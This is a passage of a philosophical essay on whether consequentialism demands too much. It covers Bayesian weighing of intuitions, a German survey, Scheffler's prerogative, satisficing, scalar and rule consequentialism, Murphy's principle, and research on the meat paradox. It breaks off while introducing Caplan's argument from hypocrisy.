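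A colleague who starts at 60 per cent trusts his moral sense more. He thinks that a true moral claim would seem false to him only 20 per cent of the time, and a false one 90 per cent of the time. His odds fall to 1.5 × 0.2 ÷ 0.9 = 0.33, a credence of 25 per cent. The two agree about Singer's argument and feel the same intuition, but she still thinks the conclusion is probably true and he now thinks it is probably false, because they disagree about how often a true but demanding claim would seem false.

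We can also work out what they should think if the conclusion had not seemed false to them:

| P(seems false if true) | P(seems false if false) | Credence if it seems false | Credence if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 57% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 25% | 92% |

On the teacher's figures, she should expect nearly every demanding claim to seem false, so she learns little about whether a claim is true when it does. She would learn more from a demanding claim that didn't seem false.

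The same rule applies to Carlsmith's point about price. Whether a few thousand dollars can save a life depends on mosquitoes, medicines and poverty, not on whether Singer's principle is true. That price is equally probable whether the principle is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the price does not change the odds that the principle is true.

People can misapply the rule in two ways. The first is to count the intuition twice. If the teacher already doubted Singer's premises because she disliked their conclusion, her 60 per cent includes the intuition, and she should not lower it again. The second is to treat many people's intuitions as independent when they are not. If ten people each had an intuition as weak as the teacher's, and their errors were unrelated, together these intuitions would lower her confidence from 60 per cent to about 32 per cent. If all ten found the conclusion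 incredible because they grew up in the same society, their intuitions would be little better evidence than one person's, and she should stay close to 57 per cent.

### Whether demandingness intuitions are reliable

Braddock (2013) argues in *Defusing the Demandingness Objection* that the intuitions behind the objection are unreliable. His argument applies beyond consequentialism, because people raise the same objection against many moral views, including some in applied ethics and political philosophy. He calls it a local sceptical argument, meaning that it casts doubt on judgements that a view demands too much without implying that we should distrust every moral judgement.

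*Consequentialist Demands, Intuitions and Experimental Methodology* lists several things that other philosophers have suggested might distort such judgements, citing Singer, Kagan and Peter Unger. People may lack information, for instance about how cheaply a charity can save a life, or they may not have thought clearly. They may fail to imagine what it is like to lose a child to malaria, although they can easily imagine losing their own house. They may have some other psychological failing, such as a tendency to believe what suits them. Finally, they may be responding to something other than the size of the demand.

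A debunking argument holds that a belief lacks support because its cause has nothing to do with its truth. Suppose a man thinks that giving away a third of his salary would be absurd, but only because nobody he knows gives more than 1 per cent. He would have thought the same whether or not people ought to give a third. His intuition is therefore equally probable either way, so by Bayes' theorem it should not change his credence that people ought to give that much.

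But a successful debunking argument only removes a piece of evidence against the demanding conclusion, without adding any in its favour. If the man had a credence of 20 per cent in the conclusion before he consulted his intuition, he should go back to 20 per cent. To persuade him to give more, a consequentialist still needs something like Singer's argument.

We can give an intuition less weight without proving that it comes from a bias. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, recommends being especially suspicious of intuitions that fit the pattern of a known bias, even if we feel sure that the bias is not the whole explanation. The feeling that we may keep most of our money fits such a pattern well, since we would expect people who want to keep their money to feel this way. Beckstead also recommends judging a moral view by how well it does over whole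 classes of cases, rather than rejecting it because of a few counterexamples.

Peter Railton, and James Woodward and John Allman, defend intuitions by arguing that they come from sophisticated learning systems, which would explain how a person can judge a situation well without being able to say why. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* replies that philosophers who rely on an intuition must still give a reason to trust it. That seems especially true of intuitions about distant strangers, since people learn from their mistakes by finding out about them. A man who snubs a friend soon sees that he has hurt her, but someone who keeps $5,000 that could have gone to a malaria charity never meets the family who lost a child.

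Knobe, in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, concludes from about two decades of experiments that philosophical intuitions vary less than early studies suggested. This is evidence against the worry that they are mere accidents of upbringing or mood, but it doesn't show that they are trustworthy, because a bias that everybody shares would be just as stable.

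### Who has to defend an intuition

Sobel asked critics to defend the distinction between the costs a theory requires and those it permits. Tedesco (2011), in *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism*, points out that critics can ask why they should have to defend it. He compares the methods of two consequentialists who both use reflective equilibrium. Kagan accepts that morality is extremely demanding, and he forbids "dangling distinctions", which we draw without being able to say why they matter. Hooker has made his theory less demanding in response to the objection, and he thinks that some intuitions have "independent credibility" and need no further proof.

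Both methods seem reasonable. We should not draw moral distinctions that we cannot support, but Kagan and Hooker agree that explanations have to stop somewhere, so some distinctions will have to go unexplained. A critic who thinks that Joe may keep his kidney owes Sobel an explanation by Kagan's standard, but by Hooker's the critic can reply that the difference between required and permitted costs is as obvious as anything in ethics. Tedesco concludes that each side begs the question, since the critic assumes the distinction and Sobel assumes that it needs defending.

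Tedesco thinks neuroscience can break this stalemate. He cites brain-imaging experiments by Joshua Greene and colleagues that linked some moral intuitions to automatic emotional reactions, and infers that intuitions may be little more than products of our evolution and culture. If so, they have no independent credibility, and Kagan is right that we should examine each one before relying on it.

The experiments do not quite support this. Participants considered whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, not whether to give away a kidney or a salary, so the results tell us little about where the intuition behind the demandingness objection comes from. And the conviction that suffering is bad presumably has an evolutionary history too. Tedesco's practical advice does not depend on the brain scans, however. If some intuitions mislead us, and the misleading ones can feel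 as obvious as the rest, we have a reason to look for support for all of them.

### Consequentialists need intuitions too

If explanations have to stop somewhere, so do consequentialist ones. Cameron (2014) argues that any successful account of moral knowledge must rely on intuitions to some extent, while treating them as fallible. Michael Huemer, among others, holds that if something seems true, we have some justification for believing it unless we have grounds for doubt.

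This view creates a dilemma for utilitarians who dismiss the feeling that their theory is too demanding. If intuitions are evidence, this feeling counts against the theory. If they are not, utilitarians lose their own starting points, such as the beliefs that suffering is bad and that a stranger's suffering matters as much as a neighbour's. Singer's argument also relies on the reader's intuition that the man must wade into the pond. Ronzoni and Valentini consider whether utilitarianism lets us do without intuitions altogether, and argue that it cannot guide action on its own.

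The dilemma is serious for anyone who rejects all intuitions, but Braddock avoids it because he argues against only one kind. A utilitarian can say that intuitions are evidence in general, but that intuitions about demandingness are poor evidence because we know what distorts them. The utilitarian must then apply the same test to the intuitions that support utilitarianism. It is inconsistent to reject the judgement that we may favour our own children on the grounds that natural selection would have produced that judgement, but to keep the judgement that pleasure is good without asking where it came from.

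Ronzoni and Valentini argue that intuitions have provisional authority because they may embody justifications that people have offered and accepted over time. This is plausible for rules about promises and queues, where everyone affected could complain, but less so for the belief that comfortable people may keep most of their income. The people who would benefit most from that money have mostly had no part in offering or accepting the justifications for this belief.

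### Moderate principles in an extreme world

Many philosophers think reflective equilibrium favours a moderate morality, because so many of our judgements imply that ordinary comfortable lives are permissible. Berkey (2016), in *The demandingness of morality*, argues that they conflate two claims. The first is that the correct moral principles are moderate, for instance because they let people give their own interests extra weight. The second is that morality makes only moderate demands on well-off people in the world as it is. He accepts that reflective equilibrium can support the first claim, but thinks the second is much harder to support this way than moderates suppose.

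A principle can seem moderate and still demand a great deal, as the income figures in the previous section show. Suppose a principle allows a woman earning $60,000 to count her own well-being ten times as heavily as a stranger's. Hardly anyone would call that principle extreme. But an extra dollar is worth 60 times as much to someone living on $1,000 a year as it is to her, so she must give until it is worth only ten times as much, which happens when she is down to about $10,000. She would have to count her own well-being 60 times as heavily to be free to keep everything.

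How much a principle demands therefore depends on how many people need help and how cheaply others can provide it. If only a few people were poor, a principle that lets a person favour herself by a factor of ten might require her to give only a few dollars a year. She may have a reliable sense of whether that factor is reasonable, but an intuition that the resulting demands must be modest is partly a guess about the state of the world, and Carlsmith's comparison is a reason to avoid such guesses.

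Defenders of moderation can reply that their judgements about actual lives are evidence too, and that if a principle implies that nearly everyone they admire acts wrongly, they should revise the principle, as reflective equilibrium allows. Berkey answers that we have strong grounds to think such intuitions unreliable, and he criticizes two defenders of moderate views, Samuel Scheffler and Richard Miller, for depending on them. He concludes only that we must take seriously the possibility that moderate principles imply far more than moderates usually accept, and does not claim to have proved that morality is very demanding.

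### A survey of the German population

Most of this debate assumes that people find consequentialism too demanding. In *Consequentialism and Its Demands*, Tanyi and Bruder (2014) tested this assumption with 1,001 people recruited online, who largely matched the German adult population in gender, age and education. They used Portmore's version of the objection, which depends on whether people have decisive reason to do what consequentialism requires.

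Participants read eight short scenarios in which they could either do what consequentialism supposedly required or follow their own interests. In one, a freezing homeless person asks for money for a warm jacket, and the participant has no cash but could give away their own jacket. In another, the participant inherits just enough money for a long journey, and a charity asks for money to treat deadly diseases in Africa.

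Tanyi and Bruder varied the financial and emotional sacrifice in each scenario. In the least demanding version of the first scenario, the jacket cost €30 and meant nothing special to its owner. In the most demanding version, it cost €180 and had been the owner's favourite for years. The other two versions paired the cheap jacket with strong attachment and the expensive one with none. Each participant saw all eight scenarios in just one of the four versions, and answered three questions about each scenario: what they would do, what was the thing to do overall, and what morality demanded.

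Tanyi and Bruder left two scenarios out of the main analysis because few participants favoured self-interest in them. One was about standing up for colleagues who faced discrimination, and the other was about refusing to recommend a factory that would pollute scarce groundwater. Leaving them out made the results look more favourable to the objection.

As the objection would lead us to expect, participants saw less reason to do what consequentialism required when it involved a greater sacrifice. Both kinds of sacrifice had this effect, although neither effect was large. But even in the most demanding versions, fewer than 55 per cent of participants, on average, thought that they had more reason to follow their own interests, and nearly half of those still thought that morality demanded the sacrifice. Fewer than 29 per cent of all participants fully supported the objection by answering both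 that they lacked decisive reason to make the sacrifice and that morality did not demand it.

Tanyi and Bruder had reasoned that an overwhelming majority would reject the most demanding requirements if the objection were right about what people find intuitive. Studies of other intuitions have found around 90 per cent agreement. Education made little difference. Averaged over all the versions, 45 per cent of those with the least schooling favoured self-interest, against 40 per cent of those with more. Even when the demands were highest, the figure stayed below 57 per cent in every group. Tanyi and Bruder conclude that there is reason to doubt that people widely share the intuition, but they do not claim to have shown that it does not exist.

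Critics might say that the scenarios were not extreme enough. Tanyi and Bruder reply that the demandingness objection gets its force from everyday situations, so everyday situations are the right test. But most of the scenarios describe a single sacrifice, though some, such as giving up a good job, are large. Consequentialism alarms people because it requires repeated sacrifices, such as the jacket today, the holiday next month and something else after that. Someone could think that the homeless person should have the jacket and still reject a theory that requires such sacrifices indefinitely.

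Another difficulty is that participants asked what morality demanded could choose only between keeping the jacket and giving it away. They could not answer that morality leaves the choice to them. Someone who thinks that giving away the jacket is good but not required might well have picked it as the morally better act, and their answer would then have counted as agreement with consequentialism. This could account for some of the participants recorded as thinking that morality demanded a sacrifice they had no decisive reason to make.

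*The Division of Normativity and a Defence of Demanding Moral Theories* argues that morality is only one source of reasons, alongside friendship, prudence and the things people love doing. It cites Singer's example of Helen, who accepts that morality would justify her in keeping only what she needs, but badly wants to go hiking in the mountains. She doesn't think this desire morally justifies spending the money, but she doesn't think spending it would be irrational either. If Helen is right, people who feel that they don't have to give so much may be right about what they have most reason to do, and mistaken only in taking it for a fact about morality. Portmore would disagree, because he thinks morality can require only what we have decisive reason to do. Singer can accept this view of Helen's choice, but he then has to admit that she can agree with every step of his argument and still reasonably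 spend the money on hiking.

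## Versions of consequentialism that ask for less

Helen admits that she has no moral excuse for spending the money on a hiking trip. Some consequentialists think she should have one. They still judge acts by their outcomes, but they change the theory so that people on comfortable incomes no longer have to give away most of what they have. If Sobel is right that being demanding is not in itself a fault in a theory, they need a better reason for these changes than that the new theory is less demanding.

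To compare the changes, suppose an engineer takes home $100,000 a year and can give some of it to a malaria charity in gifts of $10,000. Each gift does other people 40 units of good. The first lowers her own well-being by only 1 unit, because she would hardly miss the money, but each further gift lowers it by more than the last.

| Gift | Cost to her | Good to others | Total net good so far |
|---|---|---|---|
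| 1st | 1 | 40 | 39 |
| 2nd | 2 | 40 | 77 |
| 3rd | 3 | 40 | 114 |
| 4th | 5 | 40 | 149 |
| 5th | 9 | 40 | 180 |
| 6th | 15 | 40 | 205 |
| 7th | 25 | 40 | 220 |
| 8th | 45 | 40 | 215 |

On the standard theory, she must make seven gifts and live on $30,000, because that produces the most good. An eighth gift would harm her more than it would help anyone else.

### Scheffler's prerogative

Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, proposes an "agent-centred prerogative", which lets people count their own interests up to M times as heavily as anyone else's. A person may decline the best act as long as:

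M × cost to the agent ≥ benefit to others forgone

Suppose M is 10. The engineer must make the first three gifts, since even with the third she loses only 3 units, which count as 30, and others gain 40. With the fourth she loses 5 units, which count as 50, so she may keep the money. She may also give it away, because the prerogative never requires her to favour herself. The fourth to seventh gifts are therefore supererogatory.

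How much she must give depends on M, and the right value of M may vary from loss to loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* discusses a version in which people may give their own losses more weight the more they have already sacrificed. If the engineer could multiply her losses by 15 after two gifts, the third would count as 45 and she could stop at two. This version sets no fixed cap on total sacrifice, so someone who has already given a great deal must still save a drowning child if the only loss is a wet pair of trousers.

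Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, objects that the prerogative also permits people to do harm, because it ignores whether someone causes a loss or only fails to prevent it. Suppose the engineer could gain 5 units by selling a car with faulty brakes to a buyer who will lose 40 units in the resulting crash. Her 5 units count as 50, which is more than the buyer's 40, so the prerogative permits the sale, just as it permits her to refuse to make the fourth gift.

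Kagan's example is a man who kills his rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Any M small enough to forbid the killing would also require people to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life, which most people think they need not do.

Scheffler answered in an essay added to the revised edition of his book. He argues, first, that the two $10,000 sums are not worth the same to the agent. The nephew's inheritance comes with fear, shame, lost friendships and perhaps prison, so it may leave him worse off. Someone who merely keeps $10,000 of his own faces none of this. The car example could work the same way. If guilt and the risk of prosecution reduce the engineer's gain by 2 units, she gains only 3, which count as 30, so she is not permitted to sell.

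This answer makes the verdict depend on the seller's conscience. Scheffler considers the objection that his rule would reward psychopaths by letting people kill for profit only if they have no qualms about it. He replies that some of the penalties are not psychological, and that a person without qualms is not necessarily better off for having killed. Both replies are reasonable, but they do not cover every case. Even when the verdict is right, the explanation is odd, since selling the car seems wrong because of what it does to the buyer, not because the seller would gain too little.

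Scheffler also proposes a "no-harm" version, in which people may give their own interests extra weight only if they do not harm others. They may still do harm when it would produce the best outcome. Under this version, the engineer may keep her $10,000 but may not sell the car, as most people would want. But it is difficult to explain why harming someone for personal gain should be worse than failing to help, without conceding that harming is worse in general. Scheffler had proposed this version in his doctoral thesis and dropped it because he thought this difficulty was decisive.

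He later changed his mind. He argues that life would be far worse if people routinely injured each other for profit than it is now, when they merely decline to spend large sums on saving strangers. So a consequentialist may have reason to forbid all such harm even if harming is no worse in itself than failing to help. Sobel thinks this does not rebut Kagan's general criticism. This argument does at least give Scheffler a reason to treat the two cases differently, but that reason concerns the effects of a general practice, whereas his original rule assessed acts one at a time.

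### Satisficing

Economists introduced the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough in order to save effort. For example, someone selling a house may accept the first good offer because waiting for the best one takes time and costs money. Michael Slote turned this idea into a moral view that an act is right if its outcome is good enough.

An outcome may be good enough because everyone in it has a reasonably good life, or because the agent has achieved a reasonable share of the possible improvement. The second standard applies to the engineer, since she cannot end poverty. If a reasonable share is two thirds, she must do about 147 of the 220 units of good she could do, and she passes that amount with her fourth gift. So she must give $40,000, including the gift that Scheffler's rule would let her withhold.

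The rule requires the fourth gift because it doesn't separately consider how much she sacrifices by giving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this makes satisficing too strict in some cases and too lax in others. Someone who could save all six strangers only by dying might not have to, but would still have to die if that were the only way to save four of them. But someone who could save all six by pushing one button, or four by pushing another, would be allowed to push the second button for no reason.

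Ben Bradley objects that satisficing even lets people actively make things worse. Suppose six children will receive life-saving medicine unless a clerk intervenes, and saving four counts as good enough. Satisficing permits the clerk to cancel two of the deliveries, even though nobody would benefit.

Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, tries to avoid this by limiting the burden a person must bear instead of the good they must do. People must do the best they can within that limit, and if they choose to bear more, they must do the best they can at that greater burden. The clerk may not cancel the deliveries, since he could save all six children by sitting still.

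Chappell measures how demanding an act is by the willpower it takes rather than by how much well-being the agent loses. On his view, an act is permissible if and only if no alternative would do more good while taking either an acceptable amount of willpower or no more willpower than the act itself. To show how willpower and loss of well-being differ, he imagines someone who schedules a large payment to charity while sleepwalking and discovers it on waking. Letting the payment go through costs as much money as deciding to give it would, but may be much easier to do. Conversely, a lazy person may find it very hard to start exercising even though it will make her feel better at once.

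He also thinks this explains why people sympathize with Joe but not Sally in Sobel's kidney case, since only Joe has to bring himself to do something difficult.

If the engineer can make three gifts within her willpower limit but not a fourth, she may stop at three. But if she wakes to find that she scheduled seven in her sleep, and letting them go through takes no more willpower than her limit, she must not cancel them. Whether she may keep the other $40,000 then depends on whether she happened to schedule the extra gifts. Chappell regards this kind of result as an advantage, because it explains why failing to help usually seems more excusable than interfering, without making the distinction fundamental.

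A fixed limit on the willpower morality can demand would let selfish people do very little, since even small kindnesses are hard for them. Chappell therefore sets each person's limit at the willpower that person would need to act with adequate concern for others. A selfish man has a high limit, but if he becomes kinder and needs only a quarter as much willpower to show that concern, his limit falls to a quarter as well.

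People who find generosity easy don't get this protection. Chappell imagines Adam, who has taken a pill that suppresses his emotions and can choose without any struggle to save five strangers instead of his best friend. Chappell is inclined to say that Adam must save the five, even though the pill will soon wear off and he will grieve for the rest of his life.

Chappell thinks the most serious objection concerns the effort people put into their own projects. Someone training for a marathon could nearly always do more good with the same willpower, so the theory seems to forbid the training. Chappell replies that giving up all such projects for life would be much harder than giving up one training session, so it may be beyond the limit. He accepts that anyone who could give them up without strain ought to. This will not satisfy people who think the runner may train because it is her life, however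 easily she could give up training.

### Scalar consequentialism

Alastair Norcross removes the requirement altogether. In his scalar consequentialism, acts are better or worse than one another, and there is no further fact about which acts morality requires. Giving seven gifts is the best the engineer can do, eight is slightly worse, six is worse than eight, and giving nothing is worst of all. There is no point in this ranking below which every option is wrong.

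McElwee (2020), in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, explains why this helps by distinguishing the claim that we are morally obliged to do whatever has the best consequences from the weaker claim that we have most reason to do it. The usual objections that consequentialism is too demanding apply to the first claim. Calling an act morally wrong criticizes the person who does it and usually implies that they deserve blame or ought to feel guilty, but saying that something else would have been better implies neither. The engineer can therefore agree that seven gifts would be better than two without having to think she has done wrong.

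In an online discussion, *Does utilitarianism “require” extreme self sacrifice?*, one commenter asked what purpose a moral theory could serve if it ranked people's options without requiring them to choose the best. Another replied that people who will accept only so much inconvenience can still use the ranking to find the act that does the most good within that limit. For example, an engineer who has decided to give $20,000 can learn that it will do more good if spent on mosquito nets than if donated to an opera house. The ranking is useful to her, but it does not settle whether $20,000 is enough.

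Scalar consequentialists would say that this question has no answer, but they seem to have changed the subject. They agree with the critic that the engineer does not have to give away most of her income, but by the same reasoning the man at the pond does not have to save the child. On their view, walking past would be much worse than saving the child but not wrong, and the same goes for murder. Most critics wanted a theory that requires some things and leaves the rest optional, and Singer also needs the man at the pond to have a duty. McElwee accepts the scalar ranking of acts from better to worse but argues that consequentialists should add an account of obligation to it.

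Elinor Mason raises a related worry that the scalar view does not properly accommodate blame and moral responsibility. Norcross responds to her and to other critics in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*. A scalar consequentialist can judge expressions of blame by their results, but those results do not settle whether anyone deserves blame.

The scalar view also does not answer Portmore's version of the objection, which concerns reasons. If the engineer has most reason to do whatever has the best consequences, she still has most reason to make seven gifts. McElwee thinks we can happily accept this, because someone who stops at two when more would be difficult or costly acts on good reasons, even if she had better reasons to continue. Nobody would ordinarily call her irrational.

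### Murphy's cooperative principle

Liam Murphy thinks the trouble with consequentialism is that it is unfair. When other people do less than they should, the standard theory requires those still willing to help to do more. Under his cooperative principle, nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part.

Suppose the need would be met if everybody as well off as the engineer gave $10,000. On Murphy's view, she then has to give only $10,000, no matter how many of the others give nothing. He accepts Singer's point that she would prevent more suffering by giving more, but denies that she has a duty to do so.

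The principle is harder to believe when the victims are close by. Two children are drowning, and two men are standing on the bank. If both men helped, each would save one child and sacrifice 1 unit. But the second man walks away. The first saves one child and could save the other by sacrificing another unit. His total sacrifice would then be twice what it would have been if both men had helped, so the principle allows him to leave the second child to drown.

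The principle limits only how much he must sacrifice, so if he is already soaked and the second rescue requires nothing more of him, he must carry it out. But it seems monstrous to let the child die even if saving her would mean losing his watch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case with money, in which two people could save a third by paying $10 each, and one of them refuses. On Murphy's principle, the other has no duty to pay the full $20.

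A defender could say that emergencies fall under a separate and stronger duty of rescue, and that the cooperative principle applies only to general duties such as giving to charity. This has some support, since many people think that someone on her way to make an urgent donation that will save two lives should stop for a drowning child, even if she will then be too late to donate. But this reply is awkward for a consequentialist, because it implies that the donor should save one life when she could have saved two.

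The first man has a fair complaint against the second, who left him to do the work of both. But the child has done nothing unfair, and she is the one who dies if the first man refuses. The same seems true of a child with malaria when other potential donors have spent their money on something else.

The principle can also be as demanding as the standard theory. If two people are drowning and only one passer-by can save them, but she would die doing so, nobody else has failed to do their part. The principle therefore does not limit her duty, and she must save them.

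### Hooker's rule consequentialism

Hooker assesses acts by a moral code rather than by their own consequences. On his view, an act is right if it is permitted by the code that would have the best consequences if a large majority of people, say 90 per cent, internalized it. People internalize a code when they know what it says and are disposed to follow it and to feel guilty about breaking it.

People have to be able to learn the code, which limits how much it can require. Teaching children to give away 70 per cent of their income would take enormous effort and make many of them miserable, and it might not work. These drawbacks count against a code that requires such giving. Also, if nearly everyone gave something, the most urgent needs would soon be met and further gifts would do less good. The best code might well require only the first gift from the engineer.

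Hooker's theory could still turn out to be quite demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that a strict rule which people often break could do more good than an easy rule which they mostly keep. Suppose people on the engineer's income would obey a rule to give $30,000 a year 30 per cent of the time, and a rule to give $10,000 a year 80 per cent of the time. The strict rule would raise an average of $9,000 a year per person and the easy one $8,000. The easy rule is better only if the extra teaching and guilt that come with the strict rule do more harm than the extra $1,000 does good, and nobody has measured whether they do.

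Critics also object that most people have not internalized the best code, and that a rule that works well when nearly everyone follows it may work badly when few do. In the pond case, rule consequentialism deals with this problem better than Murphy's principle does. Even if 90 per cent of people accepted the code, some bystanders would still walk away, so the code needs a rule for when that happens. A rule to save the second child as well would be easy to teach and would save lives.

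The same reasoning does not work for charity. In a society where 90 per cent of people accepted the best code, nobody would ever have to follow a rule to give much more when hardly anyone else is giving, so teaching that rule would take effort and achieve nothing. Hooker's test therefore gives no reason to include it, even though hardly anyone else is giving in the engineer's own society. She may then give $10,000 and stop because that would be enough in a world where other people behaved better. It is unclear why that imaginary world should determine what she owes to people in this one.

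### Whether there are other reasons to accept these theories

Murphy most clearly has a reason for his theory besides making morality less demanding, since he rejects the demandingness objection and argues from fairness instead. Tanyi remarks that this dissolves the objection rather than solving it. Someone could agree with Murphy about fairness and still think that morality may ask for enormous sacrifices, provided everybody shares them.

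The scalar view also has support that does not depend on how demanding consequentialism is. Consequentialists rank outcomes from better to worse, but the ranking does not mark a point below which acts become wrong. Chappell concedes that it is not obvious where a consequentialist could find such a point, other than at the very top. The problem would be just as serious if the best act never cost anyone more than a few dollars.

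Scheffler offers an independent reason for his prerogative. People naturally care about their own projects far more than those projects matter from an impartial point of view, and he thinks morality should reflect this. Kagan answers that consequentialists already take account of this when they count how badly people suffer from giving up their projects. The fact that people seldom act for the overall good does not show that they are free not to, just as widespread lying does not show that people may lie. Kagan suggests that Scheffler might do better to argue that close relationships and lasting commitments are valuable and need some protection from impartial demands, though he is unsure whether this would work. This argument would at least give a reason to protect the engineer's time with her children, but it would not obviously give a reason to protect her fourth $10,000.

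Hooker gives weight to our moral convictions, including the conviction that people may keep most of what they earn. Anyone who accepts Braddock's argument that such convictions are unreliable should not count that one in favour of Hooker's theory. But Hooker can also appeal to convictions that have nothing to do with money, such as the conviction that a doctor may not kill one patient to save five.

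Satisficing is the version that philosophers have the least independent reason to accept. Chappell presents it as a way to reduce morality's demands just enough to avoid the charge that they are excessive. His own version has more independent support, because he ties the limit to what people deserve blame for, and we have reason to want an account of blame anyway. But he keeps the standard theory as his account of what people have most reason to do. So the engineer may be free of blame if she stops at three gifts, but Chappell would still say that she has most reason to make seven.

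## Accepting a demanding ideal and falling short of it

An engineer who stops after two gifts can accept that seven would be better, or even that she ought to make all seven, and admit that she isn't going to. She doesn't need a theory that excuses her. Many people find this admission embarrassing and look for a flaw in the argument instead. But people who reject a claim because it is demanding are reasoning from the conclusion they want, and they may also end up giving less.

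### Two dentists

Suppose two dentists each take home $80,000 a year and read Singer's article. It convinces one of them that she ought to give away $50,000 a year, but she can't bring herself to do it and gives $8,000. The other finds the conclusion intolerable. He looks for reasons to reject it until he has persuaded himself that nobody owes strangers anything, and he gives nothing.

She falls $42,000 short of her own standard every year, but even at the highest of GiveWell's estimates, $5,500 for each life saved, ten years of her gifts will save about 14 people. Anyone who judged the two only by whether they live up to their own standards would have to prefer him, because he does everything he thinks morality requires, but he will save nobody. Her belief also gives her a reason to do more when it becomes easier, for instance once she has paid off her mortgage.

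She comes out better in the example mainly because she gives and he does not. A third dentist might reject Singer's argument but still give $8,000 out of generosity and save just as many people. A fourth might accept the argument and give nothing. So the practical case for admitting the ideal depends on whether people who admit it tend to do more than people who argue against it. Whether or not they do, another reason to admit the ideal is that, if it is correct, the first dentist is right about what she ought to do and her partner is wrong.

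### Chappell's moral to-do list

Chappell (2026), in *The train to crazy town*, argues that people should feel free not to act on their moral beliefs, because this freedom helps them to think honestly. He finds that his students' reasoning is most obviously biased when they discuss charity and eating meat, and he thinks this is because they feel they have to defend what they already do. A student who thinks that accepting an argument against factory farming would commit her to giving up bacon that evening has a stronger motive to find the argument unconvincing than one who feels she can accept it and keep eating bacon for now.

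Chappell would like people to feel more comfortable saying that they don't do as much as they should, and that the matter is on their "moral to-do list". The list should start with changes that do a lot for others and require little sacrifice. The student might stop buying eggs from caged hens this month and give up bacon later. Chappell thinks the student's next step may do far more good than continuing to defend her present habits would have done.

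Descartes did something similar in the *Discourse on the Method*. He kept his ethical views and conduct fixed while he investigated what he could know for certain, so that he could doubt freely without disrupting his life. But he meant to do this only temporarily, whereas someone with a moral to-do list can put off the items on it indefinitely.

Chappell calls declining to act on a belief a person's "prerogative", which is too generous in some cases. Suppose a landlord concludes that he has been cheating his tenants out of their deposits. He shouldn't wait to repay them until it suits him. The advice works better as advice about how to think, because the landlord will assess the evidence more fairly if he doesn't have to decide about repayment at the same time. But once he has admitted that he cheated them, he owes them the money, even though he was free to consider the question without committing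 himself to act.

### Whether people fit their moral beliefs to their conduct

Chappell thinks this freedom would lead to more moral progress, but he calls this a bet. The bet depends on people adjusting their moral beliefs to suit what they already do, which psychologists have tested mostly by studying people who eat meat. Most people enjoy meat and disapprove of harming animals, a conflict psychologists call the meat paradox. One way to resolve it is to decide that animals don't matter much or can't really suffer.

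Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, had some participants eat dried beef and others dried nuts. Afterwards, those who ate beef felt less obligation to show concern for animals in general, and gave a cow a lower moral status, than those who ate nuts. Eating beef also indirectly made them less inclined to think the cow had the mental states it would need to suffer. Because the experimenters decided who ate what, the result can't be explained simply by people who care little about cows choosing to eat more beef.

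Bastian, Loughnan and two colleagues followed this up in *Don't mind meat* (2012). In one experiment, 66 students who ate meat read about a cow and a lamb, one of which would move to another paddock to graze while the other would go to an abattoir. They rated the mental capacities of the animal bound for the abattoir lower. In another experiment, people who expected to eat meat shortly afterwards also played down animals' minds, which made them feel less bad.

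Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with the cow and the lamb in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*. They tested 959 meat-eaters and found an effect about three quarters as large as the original. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the mind of the grazing animal at 4.81 on average and that of the animal bound for slaughter at 4.66. Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat the experiment that bears most directly on meat-eaters' motives, in which participants expected to eat meat.

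In *Meating of the Minds*, Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024) asked American meat-eaters to choose a meat dish to cook in the following week, and then showed them a cow or a pig. In the first experiment, participants rated the animal's mind at an average of 4.84 out of 7 when the animal was standing in a field and 4.64 when it was going through slaughter and processing. In the second, a picture of slaughter lowered the ratings by a similar amount. But when participants saw the animal in a field and only read that it was about to die, their ratings hardly changed.

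These results do not prove that people are making excuses. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, told 80 Americans about a tree kangaroo from Papua New Guinea. Participants thought the animal was less capable of suffering if they had read that local people ate it. It made no difference whether the local people hunted the kangaroos or collected ones that had fallen out of trees in storms. None of the participants had been to Papua New Guinea, so they were not justifying having eaten the animal themselves. Bratanova and colleagues suggest that thinking of an animal as food draws attention to how it tastes and away from whether it suffers. They think this process and the wish to avoid discomfort probably work together in everyday life.

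Research on meat eating seldom separates the two. *A Structured Literature Review of the Meat Paradox* (Gradidge, Zawisza and colleagues, 2021) found that 70 of 73 papers fitted the theory that people are trying to reduce an inner conflict, but only five had measured the discomfort directly.

One set of experiments comes closer to Chappell's own proposal. If people deny that eating meat is wrong in order to protect their self-image, they should be more willing to admit it when they feel secure about themselves. *The 'me' in meat* tested this on British meat-eaters with a self-affirmation exercise meant to make them feel more secure. In the first two experiments, with 244 and 247 participants, those who did the exercise thought eating animals was more wrong. A larger, preregistered experiment with 719 participants found no such effect. Together, the three experiments gave only weak evidence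 for the idea, and the exercise did not change people's beliefs about animals' minds.

Nobody told these participants that they could go on eating meat whatever they concluded, so Chappell could still be right about his students. But the result is a reason to doubt that a little reassurance will make people much more honest. The other effects are small too. Lowering one's rating of a cow's mind by a fifth of a point is a much smaller change than persuading oneself, as the second dentist did, that nobody owes strangers anything. But he had years to work on his reasons, while the participants had a few minutes.

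### Caplan's arguments from hypocrisy and conscience

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that the gap between what utilitarians say and what they do counts against their theory. He gives two versions of this argument in *The Argument from Conscience* (2014). The first, which he calls the argument from hypocrisy, is that utilitarianism requires people to give away all their surplus wealth, yet even the most committed utilitarians come nowhere near doing so. He notes that Singer gives "only" 20 per cent. Caplan asks why anyone else should take utilitarianism seriously if utilitarians themselves don't seem to.

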